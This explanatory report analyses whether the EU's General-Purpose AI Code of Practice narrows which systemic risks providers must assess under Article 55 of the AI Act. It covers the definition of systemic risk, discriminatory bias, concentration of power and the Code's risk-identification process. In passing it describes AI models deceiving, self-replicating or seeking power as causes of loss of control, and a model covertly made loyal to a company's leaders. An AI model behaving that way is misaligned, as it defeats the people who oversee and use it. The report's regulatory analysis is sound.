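# Can the EU's voluntary Code of Practice limit which systemic risks AI providers must assess?

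## What do the AI Act and its Code of Practice ask of providers?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are broadly large-scale harms to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that arise from those models' capabilities. A voluntary Code of Practice helps companies show that they comply. Every company that signs the relevant chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code leaves any other risks to a process that each company runs itself. The dispute is over whether a provider that has assessed the four has done everything the law requires, or whether the regulator could still pursue it for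 not assessing another.

### Which models, and which companies

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots, from the models they run on, and gives model providers their own duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU, so developers based elsewhere, such as in the US or China, can also be providers.

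Only some of these models carry systemic risk in the legal sense. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 51 of the Act from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Under that article, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of experts that advises it.

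Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51(2) also uses training computation as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of computer arithmetic) in total. A model below this threshold can still qualify on test results or by Commission decision, and the Commission must revise the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it a poor guide. According to Recital 111, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only after its release, when others begin to work with it. This also makes it hard to settle in advance which risks a model poses.

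### The four duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models escape the first two of these, but not if they have systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) then adds four further duties:

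- Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".
- Under point (b), it must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The risks may stem from the model's development, from its placing on the market or from its use.
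- Point (c) concerns serious incidents, such as a death or a grave and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must track and document them, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Where appropriate it must also tell national authorities.
- Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and for its physical infrastructure.

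The argument over the four named risks is mostly about point (b). It applies to "possible systemic risks" without listing them, and the scope of that phrase depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Point (a) also matters because it makes finding risks a purpose of testing, along with measuring the ones a provider already has in mind.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made 43 numbered sets of amendments to the AI Act and left these provisions, Articles 51 to 55, unchanged. It postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category covering uses such as biometric identification, but not the duties of providers of general-purpose models.

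### Who supervises, and with which instruments

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models. Recital 31 of the 2026 regulation confirms that it has exclusive competence over these models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act. Article 3(47) defines the "AI Office" as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and provides that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, mainly advises. The original Act had the AI Office and the Board assess codes of practice together. Since July 2026 the Commission has been responsible for the assessment, but it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The scientific panel has 60 experts, according to the news site Arab 48 (*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

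Much of the confusion about the Code comes from treating five kinds of document as if they had the same force.

The AI Act is a **regulation**, a law adopted jointly by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Like every regulation, it ends with the statement that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so a provider owes the duties in Article 55 without any national law to implement them. The numbered recitals before the articles explain the lawmakers' aims. They help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties themselves.

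A code of practice has a much weaker position. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research note for members of the European Parliament, describes the Code as a non-binding document with guidance on how providers can technically implement their obligations. Companies choose whether to sign. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

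That **harmonised standard** would be a technical standard that a European standardisation body adopts at the Commission's request. Following one is also voluntary, but a company that does so gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Recital 41 of the 2026 regulation rules out that effect for codes of practice. In August 2025, Marcelin and Apraxine expected harmonised standards for general-purpose models to arrive "in a few years".

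**Commission guidelines** set out how the European Commission interprets the law and intends to apply it. The relevant ones here are the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025. They are useful to providers because the Commission also enforces these obligations, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means.

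An **implementing act** is a binding Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law. Under the procedure relevant here, a committee of experts from the member states can reject the Commission's draft by qualified majority. The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code in this way and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the 2026 regulation deleted that option on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and so hardly need such approval. Descriptions from 2025, including Marcelin and Apraxine's, still mention the option. The Commission keeps the power under Article 56(9) to lay down common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate.

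### Where the Code came from and who has signed it

The Act calls for a code. Under Article 56(2), as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* page, the AI Office and the Board must aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *Recital 116* page shows that lawmakers also wanted codes to help establish a "risk taxonomy" that sorts systemic risks by type, nature and source. A code that names particular risks is therefore unsurprising, but the legal effect of leaving one out remains open.

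According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups. Drafting began in July 2024 and went through four versions. Marcelin and Apraxine report that the first three failed to satisfy stakeholders and that the fourth met a mixed reception. Some technology companies complained that the Code's measures went beyond the scope of the Act. Both these companies and people who think the Code covers too little assume that the Act determines what providers must do.

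The finished Code has 40 measures in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers whose models have systemic risk. The four named risks appear in this last chapter, which this report calls "the Code" from here on. A newer, unrelated code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. It dates from June 2026 and rests on Article 50, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains.

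Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and Pleias. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, but on systemic risk it is in the same position as full signatories such as OpenAI. Arab 48's report of 11 October named five of the same large signatories and mentioned no withdrawals.

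The figure of 21 overstates how many companies the Code affects in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing explains that a company may sign the Safety and Security chapter even if it has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one. The public list does not separate such companies from the rest.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on it either. Providers that do not sign are still bound by all the duties in Article 55. They must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means" and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission also expects them to explain why those measures suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's.

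There is no deadline for signing the Code, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the text at least every two years, and signatories would have to sign again if it is revised. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up so that companies apply the Code consistently.

### When the rules apply

The duties, the enforcement powers and the deadline for older models each have their own date.

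| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for a code passes without one |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Guidelines |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board publish their finding that the Code is adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
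| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including the power to fine |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of new models already had to meet the duties, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Under paragraph 3 of *Article 111*, a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. The deadline depends on when each model was placed on the market, so a provider can have an older model still in its transition period and a newer one to which Article 55 applies in full.

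In late August 2026, the Commission sent companies requests for information about their safety and security measures. According to Arab 48, by 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, and Chinese firms were among those that received requests. The Commission has not named the recipients. A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

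## Which risks does Article 55 itself cover?

To know whether the Code narrows the duty to assess systemic risks, we need to know how broad that duty is without the Code. That depends on how Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and most of the disagreement is about the word "specific" in that definition.

### The three conditions in the definition

In the European Commission's text of Article 3(65), a risk must meet three conditions, and it must meet all of them:

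- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market.
- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can spread through the companies that build on a model to the people who use their products.

Only the market condition in the definition can be met in more than one way. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to any one of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, mentions one indicator of reach from the Act's annex on classification, 10,000 registered business users, but the annex uses it to classify models, and the Act has no such figure for individual risks.

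Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It sets no minimum for either, so an unlikely catastrophe can count, and so can a frequent but less serious harm. The definition also makes risk a matter of degree, so two models can pose the same kind of risk at very different levels.

The market condition is odd in a law that also aims to protect health and fundamental rights. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe two ways to read it. If "market" means trade and commerce, anyone alleging a systemic risk has to show economic damage, which is difficult for a harm such as the decline of democratic debate. They prefer to see the Union market as a legal order with fundamental rights among its basic rules, so that a serious effect on those rights is also an effect on the market. They concede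 that the wording is inconclusive, because it still makes market impact a separate requirement. They also note that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rests on the same treaty article and has no market condition, so the treaty did not require one here. Few harms large enough to spread across the EU would leave its economy untouched, so this condition will probably decide fewer cases than the other two.

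### What Article 55(1)(b) and Recital 110 add

The duty in Article 55(1)(b) covers "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The word "possible" suggests that a provider must examine risks that might meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), without waiting for proof that they do. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces the lawmakers' stated aim of imposing obligations "aimed at identifying and mitigating those risks", and a provider has to identify a risk before it can know how large the risk is. But "possible" does not widen the definition itself, so a harm that could never satisfy Article 3(65) is not a possible systemic risk.

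The word "sources" extends the assessment to the causes of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists many factors that influence systemic risk, including misuse, a model's reliability, fairness and security, its autonomy, its access to tools, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. Under the same recital, systemic risks can arise at any point in the model's lifecycle and increase with its capabilities and reach.

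The risks listed in the recital "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, negative effects on democratic processes or on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy. The recital's last example is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", so "at Union level" cannot mean that a harm must reach every member state.

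A provider therefore cannot treat the recital as a complete list. It also cannot assume that every harm mentioned there qualifies, because a recital cannot remove a condition set in an article. A court would have to read the examples together with the word "specific", and there are two main ways to do that.

### Broad and narrow readings of "specific"

On either reading, Article 55 covers every risk that meets the definition. The readings differ over how hard it is to meet.

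On the **broad reading**, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if it arises from capabilities found in the most advanced models, even when weaker models can cause the same harm. Large-scale discrimination, false information and invasions of privacy could then qualify if they also meet the other two conditions.

On the **narrow reading**, Article 55 covers a risk only if the most advanced models add to it. Many harms that any ordinary chatbot can cause would then fall outside Article 55 even without the Code, and part of the narrowing that critics blame on the Code would come from the Act itself.

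How much advanced models must add to a risk for it to count is also in dispute. A strict reading would count only kinds of risk that weaker models do not pose at all. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can already help to some extent with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and bioterrorism. The strict reading would therefore leave almost nothing in the definition and exclude most of the recital's own examples, so it is hard to defend.

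Under a comparative version, a risk can be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models even if weaker models also pose it, provided that the most advanced ones pose significantly more of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model would raise the yearly chance of a particular biological attack by 1 in 100,000, and a frontier model would raise it by 20 in 100,000. The attack would be equally severe in both cases, but the frontier model would add twenty times as much risk, so the risk would count as specific to its capabilities. The Act does not specify how large the difference must be.

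Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the comparative version is legally correct because Article 3(2) treats risk as a matter of degree and, under Recital 110, systemic risks grow with capabilities. They also argue that the broad reading does not fit Article 51, which measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training computation. Those measures would make little sense if high-impact capabilities included everyday abilities such as writing text.

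Under the comparative version, as they acknowledge, a risk that is high in absolute terms does not count if weaker models pose it to roughly the same degree. If a cheap older model one day gave as much help with a biological weapon as the best new one, the danger to the public would have grown, yet the risk would no longer be specific to the frontier. The comparison also has no fixed baseline, so a provider could get different answers by comparing its model with last year's best or with a much weaker one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" is not fixed and will change over time. Carey calls the definition recursive for this reason.

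Other parts of the Act fit the narrow reading badly. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, even if its capabilities are not. The same tension appears in one sentence on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, which states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" but that a model can also present them through its reach in the internal market. If a popular but less capable model can pose systemic risk, some systemic risks do not depend on frontier capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would resolve this by amending the Act so that one provision defines systemic risk and another determines which models Article 55 covers. As the law stands, the comparative version seems to fit Article 3(65) best, but it does not explain everything in the chapter.

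### Who holds each reading

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter are the clearest advocates of the narrow reading. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they call specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they feared that the computation threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They therefore asked the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their request suggests that they did not regard the point as settled.

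The Commission's texts have moved closer to their position but have not fully adopted it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024), a set of questions and answers, gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of how systemic risks can appear. A later version, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, kept chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples but dropped discrimination and disinformation. It gives no reason for the change, and dropping an example is weak evidence that the Commission thinks the Act excludes that risk. The later version also still says that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it do more.

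The European Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 are slightly more restrictive than Article 3(65). They describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", while Article 3(65) ties the risk to capabilities, not to the models themselves. The Guidelines also allow a provider to show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. However, that rule concerns which models come under Article 55. It does not settle whether the provider of a frontier model can ignore a harm that weaker models also cause. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice about the Guidelines carried by EU Reporter, describes systemic risks as including "risks to fundamental rights", which shows that the narrower wording did not exclude rights altogether.

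Researchers have mostly used the broad reading, usually without arguing for it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave its study participants the Act's definition and four groups of risks, including "harmful bias and discrimination". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) based its search terms partly on the examples in Recital 110. Gil Gasiola's explanation of the definition in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the conditions on market impact and propagation but omits the one on capabilities. These works show that people naturally read the definition as a list of large social harms, but they provide little evidence about the meaning of "specific", since none of these passages addresses it.

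Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, thinks the wording supports two interpretations, according to a summary of his work in the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. He worries that providers could use the ambiguity to argue that a risk, however significant, is not "systemic". Carey sees a related danger in leaving the details to companies with the most technical expertise, because they may include the risks they can measure and leave out the rest.

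The Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the definition and could read it more broadly or more narrowly.

### Discriminatory bias

Suppose a widely used model rates job applicants with foreign names slightly lower than equally qualified applicants with local ones. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so the harm affects one of the five interests. It can also spread through the value chain, because many recruitment tools may run on the same model and share its bias. Hacker and colleagues argue that biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best, and that biased credit scoring and insurance pricing restrict protected groups' access to capital. These economic effects count as effects on the market even on the commercial reading of "market".

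The remaining condition, specificity, decides whether bias qualifies. Bias easily meets it on the broad reading, and Recital 110 also mentions bias in three forms: discriminatory content, model fairness, and harmful bias with risks to "individuals, communities or societies". On the strict version of the narrow reading, bias fails the condition because weaker models are biased too.

Under the comparative version, the question is empirical, and the evidence that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Anthropic found that larger models trained on human or AI feedback can show less explicit bias. Other research found that implicit bias, which appears more in a model's associations and choices than in openly prejudiced statements, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. A large comparison across models found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context, and that larger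 models are not necessarily fairer.

Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. But wide use is a matter of reach, which the definition already covers under market impact. Counting it again under specificity would make the capability condition much easier to meet. Their best reply is probably that people use these models so widely because of their capabilities. A court could accept that reply, but since almost any harm grows with the number of users, the comparative version would then be close to the broad one.

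Hallucinations, which are false or misleading outputs, may fail the same test, because a harm that becomes less frequent at the frontier is hard to call specific to it. Hacker and colleagues cite rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models, and other research in which the rate falls as models improve. Someone arguing that Article 55 covers hallucinations would have to show that better models make more persuasive errors, and that these are more dangerous overall even if they are rarer.

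Companies that build a model into a very large platform or search engine, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, already have to assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, which expressly includes discrimination. Hacker and colleagues explain that, under Recital 118 of the AI Act, such a company is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge in the model. This could let a search company, but not a provider that only sells access to its model, rely on its platform assessment for bias.

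### Concentration of power

Concentration of power can mean that a small group uses very capable models to seize or keep control of a state, for instance by using AI to replace officials and soldiers who would refuse to cooperate. It can also mean that a few AI companies dominate so much of the economy that governments and customers can no longer constrain them. Neither Article 3(65) nor Recital 110 mentions concentration of power, though the recital does include harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security. A seizure of state power would plainly affect public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it is hard to imagine one that did not affect the Union market.

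Specificity is the main obstacle for bias, but it is much easier to establish for a seizure of power. If the plan depends on AI that can replace thousands of skilled people, weaker models cannot carry it out, so the risk meets even the strict version of the requirement. Corporate dominance is less clear, because a company might achieve it through contracts, data or an early lead with a popular product, and frontier capabilities would then not be the cause.

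The harder condition is propagation. If a provider made its model secretly favour the company's leaders, that hidden loyalty would spread to every product built on the model and clearly satisfy the condition. But if a group kept its most capable model to itself, the danger would come from nobody else having it. The provider could argue that nothing spreads across a value chain in that case, so the definition excludes this risk.

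There are reasons to doubt that argument. Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, which happens before any customer receives it. Recital 110 also includes loss of control and models that replicate themselves, neither of which needs to pass through a chain of customers. A strict reading of the condition would put those examples in doubt too. According to the European Commission's later questions and answers, a provider can also count as placing a model on the market when it puts its own AI system based on that model into service, and the exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. The law can therefore apply to internal use. Even so, the words "across the value chain" are in the binding text, and a provider that relied on them would have a serious argument.

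A power grab that depends on frontier capabilities and works through a widely supplied model thus meets the definition on either reading of "specific". If only the provider or one favoured customer uses the model, it is unclear whether the definition is met. On either reading, that depends on whether the risk can be propagated.

### What proportionality changes

A provider might accept that bias or concentration of power could be a systemic risk and still argue that a full assessment would be disproportionate. The Act allows some flexibility, since Article 56(2)(d) requires a code's measures to be proportionate to the risks. The European Commission applies the same principle to Article 55 in its Guidelines. Assessment and mitigation must continue throughout a model's lifecycle, but they should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks".

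According to the Code's recitals on the Future of Life Institute's page, signatories should match their scrutiny to the risk, particularly the level of detail in documents and reports, and need not repeat an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Smaller companies may also have lighter reporting commitments. A proportionate assessment might involve months of testing with outside specialists for the risk that a model helps someone develop biological weapons, but only a few pages of reasoning based on existing test results for a risk that looks remote.

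Proportionality is much harder to use as a reason for doing no work on a risk than for doing less, because nobody can judge what effort a risk deserves without some idea of how likely and how severe it is. The provider therefore has to take an initial look. If that shows, for example, that a model is no more biased than weaker ones, the provider may be able to stop there. On the narrow reading, it can stop because the risk does not meet the definition in Article 3(65), not because assessing it would be disproportionate. In a dispute, a provider that relies on the definition has to defend a claim about its model, which the Commission can check against test results. If it relies on proportionality instead, it has already accepted that the risk is systemic and has to explain why it did so little about it.

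The duty also covers risks that a provider already has safeguards against. Under the Guidelines, when a provider asks the Commission not to classify its model as having systemic risk, the Commission does not accept mitigations as a reason, since the model "still poses systemic risks which must continuously be assessed and mitigated". That passage is about whole models, but the same reasoning should apply to a single risk. A provider that uses a filter to block most discriminatory outputs is performing the duty in Article 55(1)(b), and it still has to check that the filter works.

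A lack of data is also a poor reason not to assess a risk. Under the Code's recitals, the precautionary principle applies to risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and signatories should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. This is most relevant to concentration of power, for which there are few past cases to measure. No court has decided whether a provider may skip even a brief initial look at a risk that seems remote, but skipping it would be hard to defend given the words "possible systemic risks".

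## Does the Code confine assessment to its four named risks?

The Code requires every signatory to assess the four specified systemic risks, and also to search for other systemic risks and assess any it finds. In practice the assessment can still be narrower than this, mainly because the signatory runs the search itself and decides which candidates count as systemic risks.

### The four risks that every signatory must assess

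The definitions are in Appendix 1.4 of the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks come from models that enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. A model can do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or by significantly increasing the damage they could cause.
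- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The appendix gives possible causes such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and models that create or improve other AI systems autonomously.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might contribute by finding vulnerabilities automatically or by writing the code that exploits them.
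- Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

These definitions cover some harms that usually go by other names. A disinformation campaign before an election, for instance, could count as harmful manipulation. But a popular chatbot that worsens its users' depression without anyone intending it is hard to call a "strategic" distortion of beliefs, and a model that ranks job applicants unfairly fits none of the four definitions. Hacker and colleagues observe that the list consists largely of traditional AI safety concerns and barely refers to fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation.

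Measure 2.1 requires signatories to identify all four named risks in every full assessment, so a signatory cannot leave one out by arguing that its model is too weak to pose it. The model's weakness matters only later, when the signatory estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the four as a "mandatory floor". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as saying that providers must always assess the four and are expected to identify other systemic risks.

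### The search for other risks

Measure 2.1 has two points, and a signatory must comply with both. Point (1) is an open-ended search for systemic risks in three steps, (a) to (c). Point (2) is the fixed list of four named risks.

In step (a), the signatory compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". A risk only has to be a plausible candidate to be listed. Appendix 1.1 sets out five types of risk to work from, one for each of the five interests in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon". These include risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, as well as risks from concentration of power and from illegal, hateful or false content.

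The examples therefore include both discriminatory bias and concentration of power, although it is debatable whether either meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). "Will" is the Code's usual word for a commitment, so a signatory that never looked at the examples would break the Code. But "draw upon" is looser than "include", so a signatory could argue that it need not list every example for every model.

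The signatory must also consider information that is not tied to any one model, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or affected groups. It must consider information about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. Point (1)(a)(iii) also requires it to consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

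Point (1)(a)(iii) gives the AI Office some influence over the search without any change to the Code. If the Office published a warning that frontier models were making a certain kind of fraud much easier, every signatory would have to take the warning into account the next time it compiled a list. Signatories would not have to agree that the risk was systemic, but a company that ignored the warning could hardly claim to have followed Measure 2.1.

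In step (b), the signatory analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Appendix 1.2 divides the features that make up a risk's nature into two groups. The "essential" characteristics repeat the three conditions of the Act's definition, including specificity to high-impact capabilities. The six "contributing" characteristics are considerations that inform the analysis:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
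- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Appendix 1.3 then gives a non-exhaustive list of possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 features of the model's configuration and surroundings, such as its access to tools and its number of users. The list includes discriminatory bias and "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", so even the technical part of the search extends well beyond weapons and cyberattacks.

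Step (c) requires only that the signatory identify the systemic risks "based on point (b)". The measure sets no numerical threshold and does not require the signatory to get an outsider's agreement before rejecting a candidate risk.

Recital (i) of the Code limits how freely a company can exercise this judgement. Signatories recognise that they should interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Where Appendix 1 is in doubt, they should read it "in good faith" in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, in Articles 3(2) and 3(65). Under the Code's glossary, the Act's Article 3 definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of the Code.

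This rule of interpretation makes it very difficult to read the four specified risks as a complete list, because the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) contains no such list. Signatories that commit to identifying "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are committing to identify every risk that meets that definition. But the rule also brings in the definition's requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and with it the disagreement about what "specific" means. A company that applies the open search correctly should therefore find the same risks that Article 55 covers, whichever reading of the definition is right. It will assess too few risks if it searches carelessly or reads the definition more narrowly than a court would.

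### How the Code treats listed and unlisted risks

Once a signatory has identified a risk, most of the remaining work is the same whether or not it is one of the four named risks.

| Stage | Specified systemic risk | Unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | Only if the signatory concludes that it is systemic |
| Scenarios and analysis | Required | Required once identified |
| Test of acceptability | Risk tiers | Risk tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
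| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required only if the signatory uses tiers |
| Decision on whether to proceed | Only if the risk is acceptable | Only if the risk is acceptable |

Under Measure 2.2, the company develops scenarios of how each risk might materialise. It then analyses each risk under Commitment 3 by gathering information that does not depend on the model, evaluating the model, modelling the routes to harm, estimating probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. The evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

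The main difference is in Measure 4.1, which covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The standard method is to define risk tiers, measurable levels based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level, so the company knows in advance which development would require stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, one tier might be the ability to guide an untrained person through a difficult laboratory procedure.

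Some harms, such as discrimination, do not fit a scale of capability tiers because a model can cause them without reaching a new level of capability. For discrimination, it may make more sense to limit how differently the model rates equally qualified applicants. Measure 4.1(1)(b) allows criteria of this kind if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four named risks. The company must still describe the criteria and justify how they ensure that the risk is acceptable. But it has more freedom to choose a lenient standard, and the forecasting duty in Measure 1.1 does not apply because it is tied to tiers.

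A company has some discretion over how deeply it examines any risk. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate", and the scrutiny should be proportionate. An unlisted risk that the company identifies could still get much less attention than cyber offence, which will sometimes be justified. But identifying a risk commits the company to state-of-the-art evaluations, modelling and monitoring, so it also has a reason to drop doubtful candidates in step (c) and avoid that work entirely.

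The AI Office can use the Model Report to notice when a signatory has looked only at the four named risks. Measure 7.3(1)(a) requires the report to describe how the signatory searched for risks of the five types in Appendix 1.1, as well as the results for the risks it identified. A report that covered only the four named risks and did not describe this search would therefore be visibly incomplete.

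However, Measure 7.3 does not expressly require a reason for each rejected candidate. A company could describe its procedure in general terms without explaining to the AI Office why it left out privacy or discrimination. Measure 10.1 partly fills this gap, because signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and give the AI Office that information on request. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a better practice. Under the template, the developer always selects the four named risks for assessment, chooses further risks by stated criteria, and explains in its model cards why it included or excluded each one. The drafting notes also remind developers to set tiers for all the risks they select, "not just the four key risks".

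### Intimate images: a worked example

Non-consensual intimate images are sexual images of real people that someone makes or shares without their agreement. Suppose a signatory is about to release a frontier model that can generate and edit photographs. The signatory has to decide whether large-scale production of such images is a systemic risk of that model.

In step (a), the company has almost no room to leave out the risk from non-consensual intimate images. Appendix 1.1 refers to risks from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, "including" risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The glossary defines "including" to mean that the items after it are the minimum that the preceding term requires. A company that draws on the example of illegal content must therefore consider intimate images too. Leaving them out because they are not among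 the four named risks would clearly breach Measure 2.1. Omission is easy to justify only for a model that could not contribute to the harm at all.

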